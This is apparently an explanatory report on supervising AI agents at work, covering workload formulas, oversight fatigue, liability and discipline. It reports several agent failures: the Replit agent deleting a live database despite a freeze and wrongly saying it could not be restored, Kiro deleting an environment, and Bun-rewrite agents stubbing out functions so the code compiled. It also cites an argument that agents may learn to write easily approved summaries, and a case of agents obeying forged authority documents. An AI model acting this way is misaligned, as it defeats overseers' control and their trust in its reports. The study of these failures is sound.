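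A haulage firm might put a camera in its lorries to detect when a driver's eyes close. A sleeping driver can kill people, and the camera directly addresses that danger. Limits on driving hours help, but a driver who slept badly can still nod off within them. A camera pointed at a driver's face all day is still a serious intrusion. The firm can reduce the intrusion by analysing the video inside the cab, sounding an alarm for the driver first, and deleting the footage unless there is a crash. With those limits the camera passes. It is probably also legal in both places, since the AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, and AB 1883 doesn't mention it.

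The answer could change if the firm used the alarms to discipline drivers, because drivers would then have a reason to cover the lens. If a driver's alarm sounds every Thursday in the tenth hour of a shift, the driver most likely needs a shorter shift.

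## How many AI agents can one person supervise?

None of the main laws on automated management limits how many AI agents an employer may ask one person to supervise. A rough calculation suggests that one person can supervise two to five agents, depending on how carefully the person checks the work. If automatic tests can do most of the checking, one person can supervise dozens.

### What the job involves

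Besides approving payments and checking letters, the insurance claims handler with five agents writes their instructions, such as which claims to take first and when to ask for a doctor's report. The handler also answers the agents' questions and fixes mistakes, perhaps by phoning a customer whose claim was wrongly refused.

The handler's job changes as agents work for longer without stopping. When an agent pauses every two minutes, the handler mostly answers questions and gives approvals, and follows each claim closely enough to notice a mistake. If the agent instead works for an hour and returns 12 finished claims, the handler mostly checks its work, and first has to figure out what it did. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its agent tool calls are to do with software engineering* reports that the longest runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, completed on its own grew from under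 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months, though most runs were much shorter. Working with an agent is already a large part of the job for many programmers, since Anthropic says Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### A formula from robotics

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people controlling several robots, proposed a formula in 2003 for how many robots one person can run. They called this number the fan-out. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person spends on it at each interruption:

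*number of agents = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

If an agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the supervisor can attend to four others while it runs, for a total of five. That number falls quickly as interruptions get longer.

| | Agent runs alone for | Each interruption takes | Agents per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick approvals | 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
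| Quick approvals, plus two minutes to recall each case | 20 minutes | 7 minutes | 3.9 |
| Proper checking | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.3 |
| Proper checking of an agent that runs twice as long and produces twice as much | 40 minutes | 30 minutes | 2.3 |

A person may not be able to supervise more agents when each agent works alone for longer, as the last row shows. If an agent produces twice as much between interruptions and all of it needs checking, the number of agents one person can supervise stays the same. That number rises only if checking takes less time per hour of agent work, for example because the agent makes fewer mistakes or a program catches them.

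Under this formula, a manager could also raise the number without improving anything. A supervisor who cuts each check from 15 minutes to five can run twice as many agents, but nobody will notice the drop in quality until the missed errors turn up.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that each agent stops just as the supervisor finishes with another. A standard queueing model instead assumes that the times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 20 and five minutes. It predicts that a supervisor of five agents will be idle for about a fifth of the day, yet an agent that needs help will wait about six minutes on average. Adding a sixth agent to fill the idle time would make the waits longer.

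Agents can also stop at the same time for the same reason. If the insurer's payment system fails, all five agents may need the handler at once, and if the handler spends five minutes on each, the last one waits 20 minutes. The handler may not know which to help first, because agents are bad at showing what is urgent. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer who compared agents to children who announce an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger.

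Missy Cummings, an engineer who studied drone operators, and a colleague found in 2008 that accounting for these delays cut the predicted number of simulated drones per operator by up to 67%. The largest delays arose because operators lost track of the situation. A 67% cut would leave the claims handler with fewer than two agents, although late letters are usually less serious than lost drones.

At least one company that supervised machines remotely gave each person fewer machines than the formula allowed. Cruise, an American robotaxi firm, told CNBC in 2023 that its cars needed remote help 2 to 4% of the time and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. The formula would have allowed 25 to 50 cars per assistant.

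### Surveys of the workload

Glean, a company that sells AI for offices, surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on computers. Half were American and the rest British or Australian, according to HR Dive. On average, they said that AI saved them 11 hours a week, but that they spent 6.4 hours on tasks such as giving it missing context, rerunning prompts, and checking and correcting its output. Glean's *AI has arrived at work. The organizational impact hasn't* calls this "botsitting".

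Both figures are workers' own estimates, and few people can say accurately how long a task would have taken without AI. Glean also has an interest in the result, because it blames much of the lost time on missing context, which its products are meant to supply. The company reports that people stop checking outputs as they tire of switching between tools. If so, the 6.4 hours could fall because people are checking less.

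The phrase "AI brain fry" comes from a study by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers.

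Workers who did a lot of oversight reported 19% more information overload than those who did little, according to Particle News. Those with brain fry reported 39% more major errors, and 34% of them wanted to quit, compared with 25% of the others. Workers felt most productive with three AI tools and less productive with more. Using three tools isn't the same as supervising three agents, though, since somebody might use one program to translate and another to take notes. The study was a single survey, so it can't establish what caused what. Hectic jobs may lead people to use more AI, make more mistakes and want to leave.

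For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. Staff who used AI worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. This is better evidence of how the extra work arises than a survey can provide, but it covers only one firm, with no similar firm without AI for comparison.

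Employers who judge staff by how much they use AI give them a reason to start more agents than they can check. According to beSpacific's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (2026), which reprints part of the article by Bedard and colleagues, firms reward employees for consuming tokens, the units of text that an AI model processes.

### Anthropic's account of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) uses much better data than the surveys, including employment records, usage logs, calendars, internal messages and 17 interviews (华尔街见闻, *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*). By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

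*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that managing agents, which it calls "meta-work", rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. It includes writing specifications for groups of agents, reviewing agents' performance, and building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The figures are shares of sessions, not of working hours, so they don't mean that employees spent 22% of their week managing agents.

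Agents spent about 80% of session time waiting for a person. That figure may overstate how overloaded supervisors were, because an agent left open during a meeting may count as waiting too. Hochstein also points out that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since an idle agent costs little to run, while a supervisor who hurries to keep it busy may approve something harmful.

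The estimates of reading time are more worrying. At 250 words a minute, reading everything their agents wrote in a week would take someone in marketing 12 hours, someone in finance 43, and someone in engineering or research 424, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. Nobody needs to read every line, because much of the text is probably of little use to anyone. But supervisors who can't read it all must rely on samples, summaries and tests, so their saying that they checked the work can't mean that they read all of it.

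The report also contains evidence that the work did not get worse. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, describes a comparison of 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. The adopters produced much more code, and colleagues deleted or reversed agents' code no more often than human code. However, the report acknowledges that the engineers adopted agents at different times for their own reasons. Deletions and reversals also count only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Anthropic sells Claude and employs people who are unusually good at using it, so an ordinary insurer should expect smaller gains and more trouble with supervision.

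### One engineer and 64 agents

In May 2026 one engineer supervised far more agents than the formula seems to allow. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes translating Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, into another programming language. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and up to about 64 copies of Claude worked on the translation at once. The job took 11 days and cost about $165,000 in computing at list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year.

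If each agent had needed five minutes of his attention at a time, it would have had to run for five and a quarter hours between interruptions, according to the formula. Sumner avoided this by not checking most of the work himself. One agent wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and another applied the corrections. A test suite with more than a million checks then compared the new program's behaviour with what the old one was supposed to do.

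Sumner mostly supervised the process. He spent three hours planning the translation with Claude and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with each other's unsaved work, so he had the instructions changed. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, some agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders, and he changed the instructions again. He managed about four groups of agents and read samples of their output.

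The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, while the new version fixed 128 old bugs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but the program is widely used and large failures would be hard to hide, so the result is convincing for work of this kind. However, he had written the first version of Bun himself, the tests already existed, and he could discard a bad attempt before any customer saw it. The claims handler has no tests for whether a refusal letter is fair, and can't take the letter back once a customer has read it.

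### Does supervising agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", partly because of how agents are designed.

Their argument starts with approval fatigue. Users who must approve every step an agent takes get used to clicking "yes", and after enough harmless requests they stop reading them. The volume of plans, reasoning and actions also makes careful reading difficult. Users therefore take shortcuts, which *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines among software developers. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is right if it passes its tests. The less of the work people do themselves, the less they understand what they are approving, and over time they may also lose skills they need to judge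 it.

Finally, if a company treats approval as a sign of success when training an agent, hasty approvals become part of the training signal. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next approval even hastier. This is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how often it happens.

Some of its remedies are for developers and others are for employers. Developers could build in "action gating", which stops an agent before a consequential step until somebody verifies it, and let people review related actions in a batch. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and split long periods of supervision into shifts. They could also separate roles, so that the person who approves an agent's work doesn't benefit from approving it. For example, a claims handler who gets a bonus for closing cases should not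 be the only check on agents that close them.

The paper also suggests tracking whether supervisors' reviews get shorter. A firm that finds hasty reviews should reduce the workload before it blames the reviewer.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but their evidence of mental decline comes largely from personal accounts and research on other uses of AI, such as essay writing. Nobody yet knows how quickly supervisors of agents decline or whether a night's sleep would reverse it.

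Sumner's experience supports a better objection, which is that good tools can replace much of the attention people now have to supply. The paper replies that people tend not to read explanations closely, and that no interface can prevent fatigue after hours of approvals. This is a good answer to the idea that agents should simply explain themselves more, but a weaker one to automatic tests, which don't get tired and which the paper itself recommends. The objection is therefore right about work that a program can test. Supervisors still need the breaks and smaller workloads for claims letters, performance reviews and most other work that depends on judgement.

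### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Suppose each of the handler's five agents asks for approval 12 times an hour. The handler then gets 60 requests an hour, one a minute, and can't investigate any of them properly. If the agents can open files and draft letters freely, and need approval only to refuse a claim or pay more than €500, there might be six requests an hour. At five minutes each, these take half the hour, which leaves time for questions, repairs and checking some of the letters.

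Anthropic argues that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily making agents safer, according to The Decoder. Its critics agree. The company benefits from looser rules, but approval fatigue is a good reason to accept its argument. An employer may drop approvals because they are slow rather than because they are useless, so it should keep checking a sample of the actions that no longer need approval.

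Some actions should need a person's approval every time, however reliable the agent has been. These could sensibly include actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, and actions that seriously affect somebody outside the conversation, such as refusing a disabled customer's claim. The list must be short, or the supervisor will be back to getting one request a minute. Payment limits also need to apply to the total each customer receives, because three payments of €400 would each pass under a €500 limit.

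### Limits on agents per supervisor

A fixed limit on how many agents one person may supervise would be harder to check than a limit on patients per nurse, because one agent can start ten others. California has limited how many patients a hospital may assign to each nurse since 2004, and an inspector can check that rule by counting. A limit of five agents would also have stopped Sumner's project, which went well, and it would still let an employer give somebody five agents that each produce more than anyone could check.

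A rule that limits supervisors' workload would be better than one that only counts agents. An employer could measure how often agents interrupt and how long a proper check takes, use the formula to get a starting number of agents, and then set the limit lower to allow for delays. It could also plant errors in the agents' output and add agents only while supervisors keep catching the errors. This takes more effort than counting. A firm might also choose errors that are easy to find, so an inspector should be able to see the errors used.

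The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems effectively, but it doesn't set a number. New South Wales's duty to prevent excessive workloads from digital work systems could also protect supervisors if an agent's request for approval counts as work that the system allocates.

### Paid checking time and the right to stop an agent

Employers that ignore checking time will cut too many jobs. By Glean's figures, a team of 20 would save 220 hours a week before botsitting, or 5.5 full-time jobs. Botsitting takes 128 of those hours, which leaves 92, or 2.3 jobs. If the employer removes five people, the others will have to skip checks or do them in the evening. Including checking time in rotas and targets, and paying for it, is therefore the cheapest protection on this list. It also helps the employer see whether an agent saves any time.

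Supervisors also need the right to stop an agent without first proving that something is wrong. A handler who sees three odd refusals in a row should be able to halt all five agents and investigate. Article 14 of the AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to provide a stop button or something similar, but most office agents probably won't count as high-risk. A stop button also needs to halt any other agents that the stopped agent has started, and record half-finished payments so that somebody can complete or reverse them.

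Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and employers may worry that nervous staff will delay the work. Employers can review the reasons for stops afterwards and improve the instructions. But a supervisor who loses a bonus for every hour an agent is idle will leave it running.

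## Who answers when an AI agent does harm at work?

Suppose one of the claims handler's five agents misreads a new policy and refuses 40 valid claims before anyone notices. The customers want their money, the handler's manager wants to know why nobody caught the mistake, and somebody has to make sure the agent doesn't repeat it. These are separate problems, since giving the handler a warning would neither pay the customers nor fix the agent.

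| Response | Who or what it falls on | Purpose | In this case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | The employer, sometimes the vendor | Compensate the people harmed | The insurer pays the claims, and perhaps damages |
| Workplace discipline | A person | Punish and deter misconduct | The handler, or the manager who set the workload, may get a warning |
| Correction | The agent | Prevent a repeat | The agent loses its permission to refuse claims |

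### The employer pays first

The insurer can't avoid liability by blaming its agent. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. According to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026), existing California law bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously.

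The same holds when software discriminates. *From Hire to Fire* describes iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose hiring software allegedly rejected older applicants automatically. The company settled with the US government in 2023 for $365,000.

A person who manages an AI agent will rarely have to pay for harm it does. Employers are generally liable for what their staff do in the course of their work, and California requires them to cover most losses that employees incur in doing their jobs. But some discrimination laws can make individual supervisors personally liable, as the employment lawyer Corbin Carter notes in *Take a Human to Work Day*, a podcast from the law firm Mintz. Carter warns that a manager who acts on an AI's recommendation "becomes the face of that decision".

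### When the vendor may be liable too

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over more than a hundred rejected job applications, is testing whether a company that sells screening software is legally responsible for the software's results. Workday says that its customers, not its software, make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the judge rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency. But she let Mobley argue that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense, because the employers had allegedly given it the job of rejecting applicants.

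Workday later argued that an agent can be liable only if the employer it acts for is liable. According to Mintz, the court rejected some of Workday's arguments and allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination statute to proceed, because Workday might be directly liable for its own conduct. If that reasoning holds, an applicant may not have to prove a case against each employer first. The lawsuit was still pending in mid-2026, and the court had not decided whether the software discriminates.

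There is a good case for making vendors liable, because they can compare results across all their customers and correct the model for everyone at once. Each employer sees only its own applicants and may never notice a pattern. Vendors can fairly reply that customers choose the settings, and that an employer who tells a tool to prefer recent graduates should expect it to reject older people. Vendors should answer for the model and its default settings, and employers for how they configure and use it. An injured worker should be able to claim from either company and leave the two to divide the liability, since only they have seen the contract.

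### Why a warning doesn't work on an agent

A written warning threatens something an employee values, such as pay, a career or the respect of colleagues. The employee can foresee the loss and behave differently, and so can anyone who hears about the warning. An AI agent earns no wages, so it loses nothing from a fine or a suspension. Adding "this is your final warning" to its instructions might change its output, as any added text might, but there is little reason to expect an improvement. *I'll Pay You or I'll Kill You—But Will You Care?* (2025), by Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, found that threatening AI models or offering them tips made no meaningful difference overall to how well they answered hard questions.

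An employer can withdraw an agent's permissions, change its instructions, switch to another model or retire the agent. Training looks more like discipline because developers use rewards and penalties, but these work by changing the model rather than by giving it something to lose, and most employers can't do this training themselves.

Firms should correct agents early, even on weak evidence. Suspending an employee on a vague suspicion would be wrong, but withdrawing an agent's access on a vague suspicion wrongs nobody, and the firm can restore the access an hour later. Firms should usually start with permissions, because an agent may lose track of an instruction, as Luna did with its handbook, but it can't use access it doesn't have.

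### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who operate automated systems can protect the technology in the same way. When the system fails, the blame falls on the nearest human, who had only limited control over it.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers reported that human error was mostly to blame. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also let a clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects that the public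 story concentrated on their mistakes and left out the people who designed the controls and ran the plant.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' probation. Prosecutors never charged Uber. The case fits the concept only in part, because American accident investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, which she could have put down. They also criticised Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that nearly always works.

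The concept helps identify people who may be taking too much of the blame, but it doesn't settle how much they deserve, because "limited control" can describe anyone from a helpless bystander to a careless driver.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

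Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company did not blame Lemkin, its customer, and NDTV reports that Masad promised him a refund and an investigation. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

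These were the right corrections, because Lemkin had declared a freeze by instructing the agent not to change the database, but had not removed its ability to do so. If he had been an employee, disciplining him because the agent violated the freeze would have been unfair, though disciplining him for giving an experimental tool access to the only copy of important data might not have been.

The agent also wrote an apology that called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". The apology may draw attention away from whoever gave the agent access to live data. It was also poor evidence of what had gone wrong, because the same agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

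### Amazon's "user error"

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused an outage in the company's cloud business the previous December. The newspaper's sources said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on (TechTarget). The outage lasted 13 hours, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

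Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. An engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. But a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent fix a problem without intervening and that the results were "entirely foreseeable" (The Stack). The employee said there had been two such outages, while Amazon says the second never happened.

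The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The permissions were too broad, and an agent used them to delete something. Amazon is right that excessive permissions are an old problem. But an engineer would usually think hard before deleting a live system to fix a minor fault, so permissions that are tolerable for a careful person may not be safe for an agent.

"User error" also leaves out who set up the role and why engineers were using the agent. Engadget reported that Amazon's leadership had set a goal for 80% of its developers to use Kiro every week and was tracking adoption. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that cleared the product. The case is close to what Elish describes, except that Amazon did not name the engineer and its statement doesn't mention any discipline. Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review before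 anyone gets access to live systems, treats the problem as organisational.

A second dispute followed in March, after Amazon's shopping website failed several times. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes an internal briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of a "trend of incidents". Roytburg reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026) that in one case an agent had drawn inaccurate advice from an old internal wiki. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that AI did not cause it. The company said its systems had allowed a team's mistake to do more damage than it should have.

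That last explanation is fairer than the February one because it acknowledges both the mistake and the weak safeguards. Requiring senior engineers to sign off on changes could help, since they are more likely to spot a dangerous one. But if a few of them had to approve everybody's work, they could end up taking the blame for failures they had little control over.

### When is it fair to discipline a supervisor?

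Five conditions should all hold before an employer disciplines someone for failing to stop an agent's mistake:

1. *A clear duty.* The employer told them what to check, not just to "keep an eye on" the agent.
2. *Training.* They had learned how the agent tends to fail and had practised on examples.
3. *Enough time.* They could do the check properly within their paid hours.
4. *Access to the relevant information.* They could see the evidence that would have revealed the mistake.
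5. *Real power to stop the agent.* They could refuse or halt it without losing pay or standing.

European aviation law has a similar principle, called "just culture". It protects pilots, controllers and other staff from punishment for honest mistakes in line with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. One reason is that staff who expect punishment hide their mistakes, and the organisation then can't learn from them.

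Suppose the claims handler approves 200 requests in an eight-hour day. The 200th is a payment to the wrong bank account, and the insurer loses €4,000. The handler had two days of training and a written duty to check each account number against the customer's file. On these facts, discipline might seem fair.

But 200 requests in 480 minutes leaves 2.4 minutes for each, with no breaks. If opening the file and comparing the details takes five minutes, the day's checks would take almost 17 hours. The approval screen showed only the agent's summary, which gave the wrong number with no sign of uncertainty. The handler could have paused the agents, but would have missed the daily target and lost a bonus. The third and fifth conditions aren't met, and the fourth is doubtful, so the employer shouldn't discipline the handler. It should instead look at the manager who set the target, who probably had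 the figures and the power to change them.

The handler would not be excused if they had only 20 requests that day, with the customer's account number on the same screen, and approved them all in a minute to leave early. The same is true if they knew the payment was wrong or had written a program to click "approve" automatically. The five conditions excuse only people who couldn't reasonably have done better, and they don't reduce what the insurer owes its customer.

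### Discipline for overriding the AI

Some workers risk punishment for not following an AI system. In 2025 the Associated Press reported the case of Adam Hart, an emergency nurse in Nevada. His hospital's software flagged one of his patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and the protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid. Hart saw that the patient was on dialysis, so the extra fluid could be harmful. The supervising nurse told him to follow the protocol anyway, but a doctor intervened.

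On 30 September 2026, Governor Newsom of California acted on four bills about such tools. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a blog post by Azra Bihorac, compares them.

| Bill | Main effect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1979 | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when AI informs care | Signed |
| SB 503 | Developers and users of clinical tools must look for biased effects and reduce them | Signed |
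| AB 2575 | Would have protected health workers from retaliation for overriding AI | Vetoed |
| SB 903 | Would have required a professional to interpret mental health questionnaires that AI had scored | Vetoed |

AB 1979 also bars facilities from using AI to do work that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026). A hospital therefore can't have an AI manager direct a care assistant in a task that requires a nurse's licence. But the law doesn't mention retaliation, and it gives a nurse in Hart's position no specific way to complain about a penalty.

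AB 2575 would have filled that gap. Under the June version, an employer could not have punished a worker "based solely on" overriding or relying on a clinical tool, and the worker could have complained to the state's Labor Commissioner. Covering both choices was wise, because protecting only overrides would have given staff a reason to reject good advice. The word "solely" weakened the protection, because a hospital could have said it also objected to the delay.

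According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of his veto message, Newsom argued that the Labor Commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards outside the office's expertise. The concern is reasonable, because the Commissioner could hardly judge whether withholding fluid from a dialysis patient was medically sound. But the Commissioner could have asked a licensing board for advice, and in some cases would have had to decide only why the hospital acted.

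The bill's other main provision dealt with the crumple zone directly. Suppose a tool recommends a dangerous dose, a nurse follows it and the patient is injured. The developer or hospital might argue that the nurse's failure to override the tool was a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the causal link between the tool and the injury. AB 2575 would have barred that argument, although defendants could still have offered evidence that other people shared the fault. According to Nonalgorithmic, the veto message doesn't discuss this provision.

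National Nurses United, a union, exaggerated when it said the veto gives hospitals "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI (Targeted News Service). California already forbids health facilities to retaliate against staff who complain about the quality of care. But overriding a tool is not necessarily a complaint, so that law leaves a gap. The California Hospital Association objected that an earlier version of AB 1979 held the institution responsible for judgement that only the individual clinician can exercise. The signed law requires only "reasonable steps". Despite the veto, unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for, according to Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*.

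Refusing to use AI at all is different from overriding a particular result. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said in 2025 that he had dismissed engineers who failed to try AI coding tools within a week and had no good reason. Employers can usually decide which tools their staff use, and an engineer who won't try one is in a weak position. But an employee who declines to approve work they haven't had time to check is doing the job properly, and an employer that punishes them for it should not rely on their approval later.

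### Agents that manage other agents

Responsibility is harder to trace when the immediate supervisor is also an agent. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent, Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. They later added an agent chief executive, Seymour Cash, to keep Claudius from giving away the profits. In its December 2025 account of the second phase, Anthropic reported that discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" all night. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite Cash's management.

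Cash was also little help with the law. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions months later at a fixed price, both agents supported the idea until somebody pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The agents ran on the same model, which may be why they so rarely caught each other's mistakes. These were 2025 models and newer ones would probably do better, but a second agent with the same weaknesses is still a poor substitute for an independent check.

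When The Wall Street Journal tried a version of the shop in its newsroom, reporters forged board-meeting documents suspending Cash's authority, and the agents accepted them. A chain of agents therefore needs a reliable way to verify who may give it orders.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's government published in January 2026, asks organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions in advance, make people meaningfully accountable for it, and require human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to the agent, person or organisation it acts for. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

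In practice, a firm needs a register of its agents, with an entry for each:

> The claims lead agent started Claims agent 3. Priya Nair, the claims manager, is its owner, and Tom Weiss is the deputy owner. The agent may read files, draft letters and propose payments of up to €500. It may not refuse claims or start other agents. Its instructions were last changed on 2 November. Either owner can stop it from the claims dashboard.

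The firm also needs logs that connect each action to the agent that took it, the agent that assigned it and the person who started the chain. No agent should be able to give another agent more permissions than it has itself. Otherwise, a lead agent that can't delete records could start an assistant that can.

Naming someone as an agent's owner doesn't make that person guilty of whatever goes wrong. If Nair owns 300 agents and can't change their permissions, listing Nair in the register only gives the firm someone to blame. The five conditions should apply to owners as well as to the staff who approve individual actions. A firm that can't find an owner with enough time and authority shouldn't run the agent.

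A firm can keep a register of its AI agents without treating them as staff. In July 2024 Lattice, an American company that makes personnel software, announced that it would give AI workers employee records, with managers, goals and performance measures. It dropped the plan within days, after complaints that this put software on the same footing as people. Recording who manages each agent and what it may do was a sound idea, but that information belongs in an inventory of the firm's systems, because personnel files exist partly to protect employees, who can lose their jobs in a way that agents can't.

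## What protects people who work beside robots?

A robot can injure someone permanently, whereas an insurer can reverse a payment that its AI agent got wrong. The engineers who write robot safety standards therefore concentrate on preventing contact or making it gentle, and their rules are much more exact than those for office agents. The robot standards are much vaguer about how fast people must work around a robot and what happens to someone who stops one.

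### Four kinds of robot

| Robot | How it can hurt someone | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced industrial robot | Strikes or crushes a person who goes inside the fence | A gate that stops the robot when it opens |
| Collaborative robot, or cobot | Traps a hand against a table, or cuts it with a sharp tool | Limits on distance, speed and force |
| Mobile warehouse robot | Hits someone, runs over a foot or drops its load | Scanners that slow or stop it |
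| Humanoid | Does anything an arm can do, and can also fall on people | Mostly keeping people away |

Fences protect workers well, except when someone has to go inside them. Larry Layne, a researcher at NIOSH, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017. Most involved stationary robots, and many of the victims were doing maintenance.

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is usually lighter and slower than a conventional industrial robot, but the arm is only part of the danger. IDEC, which makes industrial controls, points out that under the current standards, only a whole application can be called collaborative, including the tool and the workpiece. An arm that can safely bump into someone while holding a sponge may not be safe with a knife.

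### Keeping a safe distance

The main international standards for industrial robots are the two parts of ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that Part 2 now includes the rules for collaborative work, which ISO used to publish separately. The three methods for collaborative work are letting a worker guide the arm by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting.

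With speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before a person can reach it. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula for the minimum distance from ISO's earlier specification:

*Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr*

*Sh* is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops. *Sr* is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake, and *Ss* is how far it moves while braking. The other three terms are margins. *C* allows for a hand or foot that gets past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. *Zd* and *Zr* allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

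Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds. A person is usually assumed to walk at 1.6 metres a second, so they cover 0.8 metres in that half second. The robot moves 0.1 metres before it brakes and 0.2 metres while braking. With 0.2 metres for the margins, the distance is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres. These values are realistic, as an experiment with a real cobot in *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019) used the same walking speed and reaction time, and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds.

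The distance is quite sensitive to the assumptions:

| Situation | Person | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Margins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.80 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.30 m |
| Robot at half speed, so it stops in 0.2 seconds | 0.48 m | 0.05 m | 0.05 m | 0.20 m | 0.78 m |
| Worn brakes, so it stops in 0.6 seconds | 1.12 m | 0.10 m | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 1.72 m |
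| Person hurrying at 2.5 metres a second | 1.25 m | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.20 m | 1.75 m |

The last row matters to managers as well as engineers. If an employer sets a quota so high that people run, a safety distance that an engineer correctly calculated for walking may be too short.

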